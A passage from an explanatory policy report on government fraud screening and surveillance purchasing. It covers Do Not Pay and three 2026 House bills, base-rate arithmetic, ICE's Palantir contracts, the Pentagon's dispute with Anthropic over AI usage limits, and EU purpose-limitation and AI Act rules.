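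The losses are far larger than the savings. GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Agencies also estimate their *improper payments*, which are payments they should not have made or that were for the wrong amount, whether because of fraud or by mistake. GAO reported in February 2026 that these came to $162 billion in fiscal 2024. The two estimates overlap, so they can't be added together, but the $175 million in savings is only about a tenth of 1% of the improper payments and an even smaller share of the fraud losses.

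The Cato Institute's *Treasury’s Do Not Pay System Prevents Nearly $100 Million in Payment Errors* made a similar comparison using an interim figure from the summer. The libertarian think tank saw the gap as a reason to expand the service. GAO also wants agencies to use it more widely.

Estimates of savings are less independent than estimates of losses. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which runs the Treasury's Do Not Pay service, says on its page *Do Not Pay* that the Treasury and the service helped to "prevent, detect, and recover" $11.7 billion in fiscal 2025. That total combines payments that were stopped with money that officials found or recovered afterwards. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* summarises a report sponsored by Socure, a company that sells fraud checks. According to that report, checks against Social Security's full death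 records identified, prevented or recovered $113.5 million in the first year of a pilot, about 23 times the pilot's cost.

A return of roughly that size is plausible, because the check is cheap and a death record is strong evidence that a payment should stop. The same report indicates how much basic checks might have saved during the pandemic. The inspectors who oversaw the spending estimated that three relief programmes paid out about $79 billion on fraudulent claims that used stolen or invalid Social Security numbers.

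### Three bills to enlarge the system

In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed three bills that would extend this screening. The first, H.R. 8463, passed by voice vote on 8 June. It would require agencies to screen everyone who receives or seeks a federal payment, and would let the Treasury add new kinds of personal data after giving public notice (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill would also loosen the oversight rules that Congress set for computer matching in 1988. Small yes-or-no checks would no longer count as matching programmes, and agencies that signed a standard agreement could skip their own review boards.

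H.R. 8463 would also prevent staff from browsing the underlying records, and anyone who unlawfully disclosed information could face five years in prison. The Treasury would have to report to Congress every quarter on how often it corrected wrong data, which would begin to fill the gap in its present figures. But the bill would allow Do Not Pay information to be used for "law enforcement or investigative purposes", not only those related to fraud. How much the police could learn would depend on the confidentiality rules for each source of data, which a separate clause preserves.

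The other two bills passed on 10 June. H.R. 8464 seeks to stop agencies from paying when there is an elevated risk of fraud, as Edwards (2026) explains in *House passes 11 oversight bills targeting fraud and improper payments*. *House Votes to Expand Treasury Oversight of Safety Net Payments* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) records the vote as 218 to 200. H.R. 8312 would create an inspector general for fraud inside the Treasury. It would also require the Treasury to make data-sharing agreements with other agencies and some private bodies, according to the bill summary in *119th Congress > House > Vote 578* (2026), from the congressional vote database Voteview. The bill passed by 240 to 181, with 28 Democrats in favour.

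Supporters argue that money is hard to recover once it has gone. Government Executive's *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, told the House that H.R. 8312 would secure a "permanent governmentwide anti-fraud analytics function" for inspectors general. The Congressional Record of the debate on H.R. 8463 shows that Comer said the bill's drafting had involved coordination with "privacy stakeholders", and that the one Democrat who spoke also supported the bill.

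Many Democrats opposed H.R. 8312 because it would move a committee of independent inspectors into the Treasury after Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general. They also cited the Center for Democracy & Technology's warning of "a master database on all Americans". They argued that H.R. 8464 could cut off benefits people need, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes More Bills Targeting Fraud in Payments* (2026).

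EPIC, which helped to bring the SAVE lawsuit, opposed all three. In *The Spirit of DOGE Is Alive and Well*, its law fellow Kunkler (2026) accepts that preventing fraud is a valid aim but objects that the Treasury could analyse everyone's data without suspecting anyone, and stop payments "without much more than a hunch". Kunkler calls the methods "unproven", which is too strong for the death check but fair for the "fraud-risk indicator" on which H.R. 8464 would let the Treasury act. H.R. 8463 defines that term to include any "network or behavioral anomaly" that would cause a loss. The $175 million result concerns only death records, which are a very different kind of evidence from an unusual pattern of behaviour.

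H.R. 8463 has gone furthest in the Senate. Newsroom America's *Senate Floor Today* (2026) lists it among the measures before the chamber on 3 December, but it is unclear whether senators passed it that day. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the other two bills yet.

### The arithmetic of rare targets

An anomaly score can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. This can happen when the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the trait being searched for, is low.

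Suppose a government tests 100 million people with software that catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 1 person in 1,000 is a target, there are 100,000 targets and the software catches 90,000. It also flags 1% of the other 99.9 million people, which is 999,000. So about 8% of the flags are right. If the target is a hundred times rarer, the software catches far fewer people but makes almost the same number of mistakes:

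| How common the target is | Targets caught | Targets missed | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 999,000 | about 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 100 | 999,990 | about 0.09% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × w)

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of targets the software catches, and *w* is the share of other people it wrongly flags. When *b* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on *w*. For half the flags to be right in the second case, the software could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 innocent people, instead of 1 in 100.

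Do Not Pay's death check seems to come close to that standard, since it returned only 1 payment in 81,000 altogether. This is possible because a death record nearly settles the question, whereas few records settle whether somebody is a smuggler or a terrorist.

Investigators can also raise the base rate by narrowing the search before they run the software, which they can't do if they search the whole population. In a group where 1 person in 10 is a target, about 91% of the people the same test flagged would be targets.

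The 1% is also an average, so error rates can differ greatly between groups. SAVE's errors fell mostly on naturalised citizens, and the Rotterdam and Swedish welfare models flagged some groups far more than others.

### Air passengers in the European Union

The EU runs a search of this kind on air travellers. Airlines send each passenger's booking record, including name, payment details and itinerary, to a national police or security unit. Software there compares the record with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

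*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites earlier work estimating that a system with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag about 500,000 passengers a year. That implies roughly 500 million passengers. If 500 of them were terrorists or serious criminals and the software found every one, about 1 flag in 1,000 would be right. The 99.9% is an assumption, because the authorities keep the true accuracy secret.

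The study itself surveyed 1,550 adults, representative of Finland's population, about how many false alarms they would accept for the sake of safety. Respondents would accept a false-alarm rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. At 14.7%, the software would flag an innocent person about once in every seven flights, nearly 150 times the rate used for the estimate of 500,000.

Wernick and colleagues had not expected such tolerance. They suggest that Finns trust their authorities unusually well, or that people find it hard to weigh harm to others. The second explanation matters for any system whose mistakes fall on a minority, because most voters will never be affected by one. Public acceptance also doesn't show that the software finds terrorists.

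### Fraud labels and new targets

The table uses a 90% detection rate for every kind of target, which is generous. A supervised model needs labelled cases to reach that kind of accuracy. Banks get these labels constantly because customers report payments they did not make. If an agency then uses the same model to find drug smugglers, the labels still mark people who stole money. The model will rank people who resemble thieves highest, and some smugglers do not resemble thieves.

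The agency could collect new labels, but there are few to collect when targets are rare. In the second row of the table, the whole country has only 1,000 targets, and the authorities may have identified a few dozen. Past arrests are more plentiful, but they also reflect where police chose to look, so a model trained on them partly learns patterns of policing. The agency could also flag whatever is unusual, without using labels, but it would mostly find people whose lives are unusual and lawful.

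Even against fraud, a model needs fresh labels because criminals change their methods. Socure analyzed nearly 100 million transaction records and found that links between identities and email addresses in the fraudulent ones fell by 13% between November 2023 and August 2025. The company thinks fraudsters deliberately avoid reusing details. A bank discovers such a change within weeks, when customers complain, but an agency searching for smugglers gets no similar stream of complaints about the people it missed, so it may not notice that its model has stopped working.

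### The price of a wrong flag

A fraud test can be excellent for a bank even if only 8% of its flags are right. If stopping a stolen payment saves $500, and delaying an honest one costs the customer $5 in time and annoyance, then in 100 flags the 8 right ones save $4,000 and the 92 wrong ones cost $460. At these figures, the savings exceed the costs as long as more than about 1% of flags are right.

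In the table's second case there are about 1,100 wrong flags for every right one. If each flag leads to a police stop, about 1,100 innocent drivers lose time for each target caught, and some are searched or arrested. The stops are worthwhile only if catching the target prevents more harm than the stops cause. That might be true if the target is on his way to plant a bomb, but it is much harder to believe if he has cannabis in his car, like the driver police stopped in Montana on a tip from the Border Patrol.

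Delaying a payment can also do harm, because a family without savings can miss its rent when an agency holds back one month's benefit. The consequences can be much worse when officials also demand past payments back, as they did in the Dutch childcare scandal. Each mistake under H.R. 8464 would therefore do more harm than a bank's mistaken text message about a payment.

Banks also have a commercial reason to count false alarms, since customers whose cards are repeatedly declined will move to another bank. Police lack this incentive because drivers cannot switch to another force. If the software prompts a stop and police find nothing, probably nobody will record it as a false alarm.

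### Do human reviewers solve the problem?

Agencies usually reply that staff use a score only to decide where to look. H.R. 8463 would bar officials from acting against anyone solely because of a match. European law requires a person to check each automatic hit on an air passenger before passing it on, and the EU's top court relies on that check to catch discriminatory results. Wernick and colleagues call this reliance on human review a "legal fiction", because the check does not change the arithmetic behind the false alarms.

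The reply has some merit, and we can test it with the table's figures. Suppose that reviewers examine every flag, correctly clear 99% of the innocent people and keep 90% of the real targets. In the first case, 81,000 targets and 9,990 innocent people remain, so 89% of the remaining flags are right. In the second, 810 targets remain among about 10,000 innocent people, and fewer than 8% of the flags are right. Good reviewers can therefore make a search mostly accurate when its targets are fairly common. When targets are very rare, reviewers raise the share of correct flags about 80-fold, but most of the people they pass on are still innocent.

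Reviewers can reach that 99% only if they have evidence the software lacked. AT&T's analysts could phone the customer, and the welfare officials who checked the pilot for Project Match could look at each claimant's case. A reviewer who sees only the records that produced the score is likely to repeat the software's mistakes. Real targets are also rare. A reviewer in the second case who spent half an hour on each flag would meet one about every 70 working days, and could easily start clearing cases out of habit, or stop clearing any for fear of being blamed for missing a real target.

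Sometimes the review itself does harm. The Montana sergeant who stopped the car was the human check on the Border Patrol's analysis, and an innocent driver would still have been put through a roadside stop. Reviewers may also defer to the software, as ICE officials reportedly did when they described a face match as "definitive". H.R. 8463 would require officials to use independent judgment about whether to pay, but it would not set a minimum review time for each case or require them to hear from the payee first.

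## How do government purchases leave later uses unrestricted?

H.R. 8463 would limit a system that the Treasury already runs. An agency can set limits earlier, when it buys the software, by stating in the contract what the software is for, whose records may go into it and when the supplier must delete them. Sometimes no other document would contain such limits. *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance* (Friedman and Citron, 2024) describes American police forces and federal agencies acquiring personal data in bulk about people they have no reason to suspect, with companies' help and "largely in a regulatory vacuum".

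### Where a limit could go

Officials normally begin a purchase with a statement of need. If a welfare office asks for software to find people who claim the same benefit twice, an auditor can later compare that purpose with what staff do. But almost anything staff do will fit the stated purpose if the office asks for a platform to search and analyse records about individuals.

Elected bodies don't always understand the surveillance technology their governments acquire. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) describes how the Seattle city council approved a police drone without realising what it was doing. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a centre that would connect all the city's surveillance systems. In San Diego, elected representatives were only dimly aware that the agency they supervised had built and deployed face recognition. Crump chose these cases to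 show how the process fails, so they don't indicate how often it fails.

Officials in a hurry can avoid competitive bidding by adding what they want to an existing contract or declaring that only one company can supply it. Both are lawful under certain conditions and may save public money. A competition would oblige the agency to publish what it wants before choosing a supplier, which gives outsiders time to object. It would not restrict how the agency uses the product, since several companies can bid to supply the same system with no limits on its use.

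An agency that gets software for free can avoid even a budget vote. In 2018 the news site The Verge reported that Palantir had supplied its software to the New Orleans police without charge since 2012, through a charitable arrangement with the mayor's office. The council had no purchase to vote on or invoice to question, and the members the site contacted had not known about the arrangement.

Suppliers write many licence restrictions for their own protection. DHS, for example, could use a tool called Locate X to see where phones had been, based on data from ordinary apps. A review published by AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the journalist Byron Tau's finding that the supplier's contracts barred any mention of the data in court records. The supplier could therefore impose a strict condition on police use, and it did so to keep the tool secret.

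An agency can also set limits when it modifies or renews a contract, if it knows how its staff use the tool. Auditors have found that agencies often don't. In 2021 GAO reported that 13 of the 14 federal agencies whose staff used other organisations' face-recognition systems did not know which systems they used. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without first completing the required privacy assessments. One employee had used the data to track co-workers.

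### Palantir's case-management contract with ICE

The paperwork for ICE's Investigative Case Management (ICM) system is unusually complete because EPIC obtained the early documents under the Freedom of Information Act and federal databases list the later orders. ICM holds the case files of Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates crimes such as smuggling. Agents use it to keep and link records on people, vehicles, vessels, aircraft, businesses and things.

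ICE bought the system from Palantir in September 2014. The contract, which ICE (2019) released to EPIC, includes a licence for 10,000 users and for "the scope of work described in" an attached statement. The licence set a limit, but ICE and Palantir could extend it by agreeing on more work.

A licence for FALCON, an earlier Palantir system, was broader still. It let ICE use the software "solely for its mission-related purposes", according to contract papers that ICE (2018) also released. That would stop ICE from lending the software to an unrelated department, but it hardly restricts what ICE itself can do, because its mission ranges from investigating smuggling to deporting people.

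#### The 2019 renewal

By 2019 ICM had been fully working for two years and needed maintenance. ICE's *Limited-Sources Justification* (2019), which explains why the agency did not hold an open competition, proposed paying Palantir $49.9 million over 42 months. ICE had invited other companies to respond that May. Four did, but ICE rejected them all because maintaining ICM required access to Palantir's source code, which Palantir does not let resellers or partners use.

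ICE also compared the cost of staying with Palantir, moving to another commercial product and building its own system. It concluded that replacing a system so soon after completing it would waste the money already spent. This reasoning is sensible for a single renewal, but ICE can repeat it at every later one, and it gets stronger each time because ICE will have spent more on adapting the software and adding records to it.

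The officials tried to keep some competition. They had bought the data warehouse and the connections to other systems separately, and they thought a future contract might open the help desk to other companies. They also promised to look for ways to remove barriers to competition before each extension. The justification has no section on how the government may use the system because its purpose is to defend the choice of supplier.

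#### What ICE added in April 2025

In September 2022 ICE placed a new order for ICM. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists it as an open competition that drew one bid. According to a WIRED report reproduced in Wancore's *ICE Is Paying Palantir $30 Million to Build ImmigrationOS Surveillance Platform*, the order was originally worth about $17 million. ICE had raised its value five times before April 2025, once by $19 million.

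The sixth change, on 11 April 2025, added a different kind of work. ICE's official notice, *Investigative Case Management* (2025), says the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS, would help officers select and arrest people for deportation, track in near real time who was leaving the country voluntarily, and manage each case from identification to removal. The system was for Enforcement and Removal Operations, the branch of ICE that deports people. 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions* reports that the records also describe the change as "complete target analysis of known populations".

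ICE cited "urgency" as its legal ground for skipping competition. It needed a prototype by 25 September, and it argued that it could not carry out the president's orders without the new functions and that cartels and gangs posed an extraordinary threat. Palantir's software already had security approval, which alone can take several months, and already processed data from many of the sources that ImmigrationOS would use. OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*, which reproduces much of the justification, gives the initial funding as $30 million for five and a half months.

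A new supplier probably could not have met the deadline, but ICE chose that deadline itself. It cited two presidential orders, one less than three months old and the other from 2017. The public notice appeared on 17 April, six days after the award, so nobody outside the government could comment on the new functions before Palantir started work.

Whether ImmigrationOS was a second use depends on how broadly one reads the original purpose. ICE could point out that ICM already supported action against immigration violators and linked to a system for managing removal orders. But the 2019 justification describes a system for criminal investigators, while ImmigrationOS gave deportation officers a tool for choosing whom to arrest. The people affected are also different, since a person can be deportable without having committed a crime.

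#### Renewal without competition

ICE renewed ImmigrationOS on 25 September 2025 for $29.9 million, again without competition, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*. The stated reason was that only Palantir could supply it, which was true by then because Palantir had built it. Government spending data republished by Voidly show that by April 2026 ICE had committed $150.7 million under the 2022 order, almost nine times its original value.

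Later purchases followed the same pattern. In June 2025 ICE announced that it expected to choose Palantir for further work on ICM, partly because of the company's past work with the agency (HigherGov, *Notice of Intent to Sole Source*, 2025). A January 2026 notice gave other companies ten days to respond to a plan for Palantir to modernise ICM and its accompanying analysis software (SamSearch, 2026).

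In February 2026 DHS signed a five-year blanket purchase agreement with Palantir, with a ceiling of $1 billion. The agreement sets terms once so that offices across the department can place orders under it. HigherGov lists this too as a full and open competition with one bid, but Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026) summarises a justification that names Palantir as the only possible maker. Resellers could presumably have bid, but only to supply Palantir's products. In April ICE used the agreement to place an $86.3 million order for the system that manages deportation cases, according to Voidly.

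The agreement also makes it easier to abandon a competition already under way. In October 2026 ICE cancelled a $5 million to $10 million competition for the system that tracks the vetting of visa holders, and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry platform. In *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, Tang (2026) reports that the justification included no price, schedule or reason for selecting Palantir, and that ICE had not yet resolved the findings of a 2022 audit of the records it was moving.

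#### Data, deletion and access

ICE can widen the use of a Palantir system without changing Palantir's contract by buying more data for it elsewhere. Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, found purchasing records that indicate ICE planned to do this with LexisNexis data. Someone who read only the Palantir order would not learn that the company's software was about to contain a data broker's records.

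According to Govly's summary, the 2026 agreement requires that DHS fully own its data and makes the supplier responsible for moving existing records into the new system. Ownership protects the department by preventing Palantir from treating the records as its own, but it does not limit what the department does with them, which is the concern of the people described in the records.

None of these published documents gives a date by which ICE or Palantir must delete anything. Rules on keeping records may exist elsewhere, in ICE's records schedules or privacy notices. However, the privacy assessment that WIRED cited for ICM dated from 2016, and it was unclear what information ICE had added since. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that ICE had never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, the Palantir program that maps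 possible deportation targets, and that new recruits could see restricted information in ELITE before they passed their background checks.

By 2025, Palantir had worked for ICE for more than a decade, under Obama, Trump and Biden (Axios, *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens*, 2025). Officials who bought a case-management system in 2014 could not have known what a president would want from it in 2025. A clause limiting the system to criminal investigations would at least have required ICE to change the contract openly before using it for anything else, though the agency could have done that in a day.

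### Buying AI that has no single purpose

ICM was built to manage investigations, but a *general-purpose model*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can both summarise a policy paper and search a million private messages for critics of the government. A contract that only describes what such a model does will not restrict its use much, so any limit has to name the uses that are allowed or forbidden.

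The White House budget office issued two memos on AI in April 2025, one of which, M-25-21, covers how agencies use it. When AI is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, agencies must test it, assess its impact, keep a person in charge and offer a way to appeal. These duties depend on how an agency uses AI, regardless of which product it bought. They do not cover national security systems, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive them.

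The other memo, M-25-22, directs agencies to include certain terms in their purchasing contracts, such as protection against dependence on one supplier and a ban on training commercial models with non-public government data unless the agency agrees. These terms mostly protect the government's interests against the supplier. The memo leaves decisions about surveillance to other rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, then drafted a standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that contracting officers would have to insert in every AI contract. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, traces the clause to M-25-22 and reports that GSA gave companies until 3 April 2026 to comment.

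Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* explains that the proposed clause would have required suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose". It would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including a developer's safety policies, and held contractors responsible for companies they did not control. The law firm imagines a business with 200 staff that sells the veterans' department a document tool built on a large developer's model. The business would have had to guarantee the developer's compliance, although it had only clicked to accept the developer's standard terms.

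In June, GSA dropped the sweeping licence from the clause and added protections for contractors, such as written notice and a chance to fix a fault before the government ends a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when a trade association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). By then the clause's title referred only to safeguarding data in large language models.

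Under the revised draft, a supplier to civilian agencies could keep its own restrictions on use. The Pentagon had decided differently.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on the appeals court's account, that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

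On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, published while GSA was consulting on its first draft, reports an order that every federal agency, including civilian ones, stop using the company's technology.

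#### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had made parallel designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal trial court in northern California ruled for the company. The court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to a later summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude suppliers who endanger the security of government systems. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also sided with the government, in dissent, in the SAVE case, wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continued use of Claude by the department or its contractors. The majority accepted that a supplier's ability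 to influence its own model could be such a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The rulings had opposing outcomes, but they addressed different questions. One concerned the government's motive for punishing a company, and the other concerned whether officials had enough evidence to act under a security law. As a result, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit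 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, but the split between the courts is another reason to rehear this one.

#### Who should decide what the software may do?

The government's argument starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a department's budget, but neither can dismiss a software company's board. If every supplier set its own conditions, a commander might have to check several private policies before using a tool in an emergency, and a company could tighten its policy during a war. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) describes the Pentagon as refusing to depend on a supplier whose restrictions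 could interfere with essential operations. Similarly, few people would want a company to decide which lawful benefit claims a welfare office may investigate.

Anthropic's side argues that "lawful" excludes very little when the law has not caught up with the technology. Much of the surveillance in the earlier cases was lawful, or officials believed it was. An "any lawful use" clause would have permitted the NSA's bulk collection of call records, at least until a court rejected it, and would still permit ICE's searches of data brokers' files. In practice, a department's own lawyers decide what is lawful until somebody sues, which is difficult for people who do not know that the government has monitored them.

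Software also removes a practical limit on surveillance. Reading the messages of a million people once took thousands of staff, so the law rarely had to forbid it. Officials can now use a model to process them all in an afternoon, even though no statute has changed.

Still, a supplier's conditions are a poor substitute for law. Customers cannot easily check them, as with Thomson Reuters' rules for ICE, and a company may drop them under commercial pressure or lose the contract to a rival that has none. The Pentagon can find other AI developers, so the strongest complaint against it concerns the penalty. It could have rejected the seller's terms and bought elsewhere without a security designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling leaves American businesses open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The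 government can reply that contractors had built Claude into its systems, so changing its own purchases would not have removed the model.

Congress could forbid the mass surveillance of Americans with AI, regardless of which company supplies it. The Pentagon would then have to obey a limit set by elected representatives, and suppliers would have less reason to write their own limits.

### Oakland's vote before purchase

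Some American cities already require an elected body to approve surveillance technology. Crump argued for such local decisions because communities differ in their crime rates, politics and the trustworthiness of their police. Oakland is a useful example because it has made these decisions both with and without this requirement. Its council once spent two minutes on the city's data centre.

After the quick approval, residents protested that the centre would let police watch the whole city, and in March 2014 the council voted to confine it to the port. In 2018 the council passed a surveillance ordinance. Before a city department seeks money for surveillance technology, accepts a grant for it or takes it free of charge, the department must submit a proposal and a written use policy to a privacy commission of residents, and then to a public vote of the council. It must do the same before using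 existing technology in a way the council has not approved. Each year the department must also report on how it used the technology.

Those requirements cover most of the gaps in ICE's purchases. A free trial or a modification like ImmigrationOS would need a vote before the supplier began work, not six days after. This would delay purchases. Police also object that a public account of their tools helps criminals avoid them. That is a real concern for some methods, but a policy can state who may use a tool and for what without revealing how it works.

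Oakland's experience is stronger evidence that public votes change how a city makes decisions than that they reduce surveillance. The council confined the centre to the port four years before the ordinance existed, so public attention had an effect without it. And in December 2025 the council voted for a new contract for cameras that read licence plates, against the privacy commission's advice.

The ordinance is also hard to enforce against people outside the city government. In July 2025 the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported that other Californian police forces had searched Oakland's licence-plate records on behalf of federal agencies. Oakland's council can decide what its own police may do with the cameras, but it has no authority over officers elsewhere who can search the records.

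## Which laws restrict reuse, and what do their fraud exceptions allow?

Data protection law covers far more organisations than Oakland's ordinance, which binds one city, or a contract, which binds only those who sign it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every company and public body that handles personal data in the Union.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

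Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from reusing it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a principle called purpose limitation. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), who study how the principle applies to machine learning, call it one of the regulation's cornerstones but add that it does not rigidly forbid new purposes.

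Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists the factors an organisation should consider under Article 6(4) when judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one. They are the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards. A phone company that searched its billing records for fraud, as AT&T did, would probably pass because billing and fraud detection are closely linked. If the company offered the same records to landlords to screen prospective tenants, the link would be remote and people could be refused a home. The company makes the first judgment, and a regulator or court normally reviews it only if somebody complains.

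According to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a German legal commentary, the original legal basis covers a new purpose that is compatible with the original purpose. Otherwise, the organisation needs a new basis, such as consent, or must give up the new use.

An Irish hospice failed this test with its security cameras. Its managers checked the footage after somebody left threatening graffiti in a staff room, noticed an employee taking unauthorised breaks, and used the footage to discipline him. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* explains that the court saw discipline as a different purpose from security. In 2022 the Court of Appeal held that the two purposes were incompatible, under an older EU directive with the same principle. The second use was unlawful even though the hospice had a good reason to check the footage and found real misconduct.

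Under the GDPR's preamble, processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud counts as a legitimate interest, so a bank can monitor payments without asking each customer's consent. The bank is still bound by purpose limitation when it later uses the data.

A national law can override the compatibility test. Article 6(4) exempts processing based on consent, or on a law that is a "necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" for certain public aims. Prighter's *Article 23* lists national security and the prevention and prosecution of crime among them. Tax and social security also qualify, so a government can usually connect a fraud programme to at least one of these aims.

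In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to a Swedish builder's staff register. Swedish law required the register so that tax inspectors could check who was working on a site, but a customer who disputed the builder's bill wanted it as evidence of the hours worked. The Court accepted that national law could authorise this second use, provided that the law was necessary and proportionate and the judge weighed the workers' interests. The proportionality condition can defeat a law, as the SyRI legislation failed to strike this kind of balance.

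Lawyers disagree about how much freedom Article 6(4) of the GDPR gives national parliaments to authorise reuse. Thomas Helbing's *Opening Clauses and National Law (Article 6(2), (3) GDPR)* argues that it is only a compatibility test and gives them no new power to do so. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has interpreted it as giving them more freedom.

Britain has moved further from the compatibility test. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, from the law firm Kennedys, explains that a 2025 statute lists conditions under which an organisation no longer needs a traditional compatibility assessment, including when the purpose is detecting and preventing crime. The organisation still has to show that the processing is necessary for that purpose, but it no longer has to ask whether the people who supplied the data would have expected it.

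### The AI Act's ban and high-risk list

The GDPR protects personal data, so it has less effect when an agency adopts a method without the records. The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself.

Article 5 of the Act bans some uses of *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score may not lead to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A benefits office that cut people's payments because of a poor score from a shopping app would probably break the first of these rules, which works much like purpose limitation.

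The ban on social scoring may be narrower than it sounds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discusses police software that monitors online posts and flags people as possible extremists. The Commission concludes that this is not social scoring because the monitoring targets radicalisation within specific contexts.

The law also lists *high-risk* uses, which remain lawful if the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, public benefits, law enforcement and migration. A system's classification depends on its "intended purpose", as its *provider* describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. In the same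 draft, European Commission officials warn that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them.

Classifying a tool by its intended purpose can overlook later uses of its data. The draft leaves cameras that read number plates off the high-risk list for law enforcement because they are meant to identify vehicles, not people. But it acknowledges that the stored data could later reveal individuals' travel patterns, and Border Patrol has used such cameras in this way in the United States.

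The guidelines are not binding. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

#### The carve-out for financial fraud

The high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, but it excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The draft's example is a tool that spots forged identity documents or altered payslips in loan applications. Fraud detection must be the system's main purpose.

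According to the draft, a fraud-detection system stays outside the credit category even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A lender might therefore refuse an applicant because software that never had to meet the high-risk requirements wrongly linked them to a fraud ring. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule that components which jointly shape a decision count as one system.

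The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering software, but that software is normally outside the credit category anyway because it doesn't assess whether someone can repay. Health and life insurance have no fraud exception. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that insurers' risk and pricing software stays high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system.

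#### The carve-out for identity verification

The biometric category covers *remote biometric identification*, or identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a stored collection. It excludes verification whose "sole purpose" is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, according to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*.

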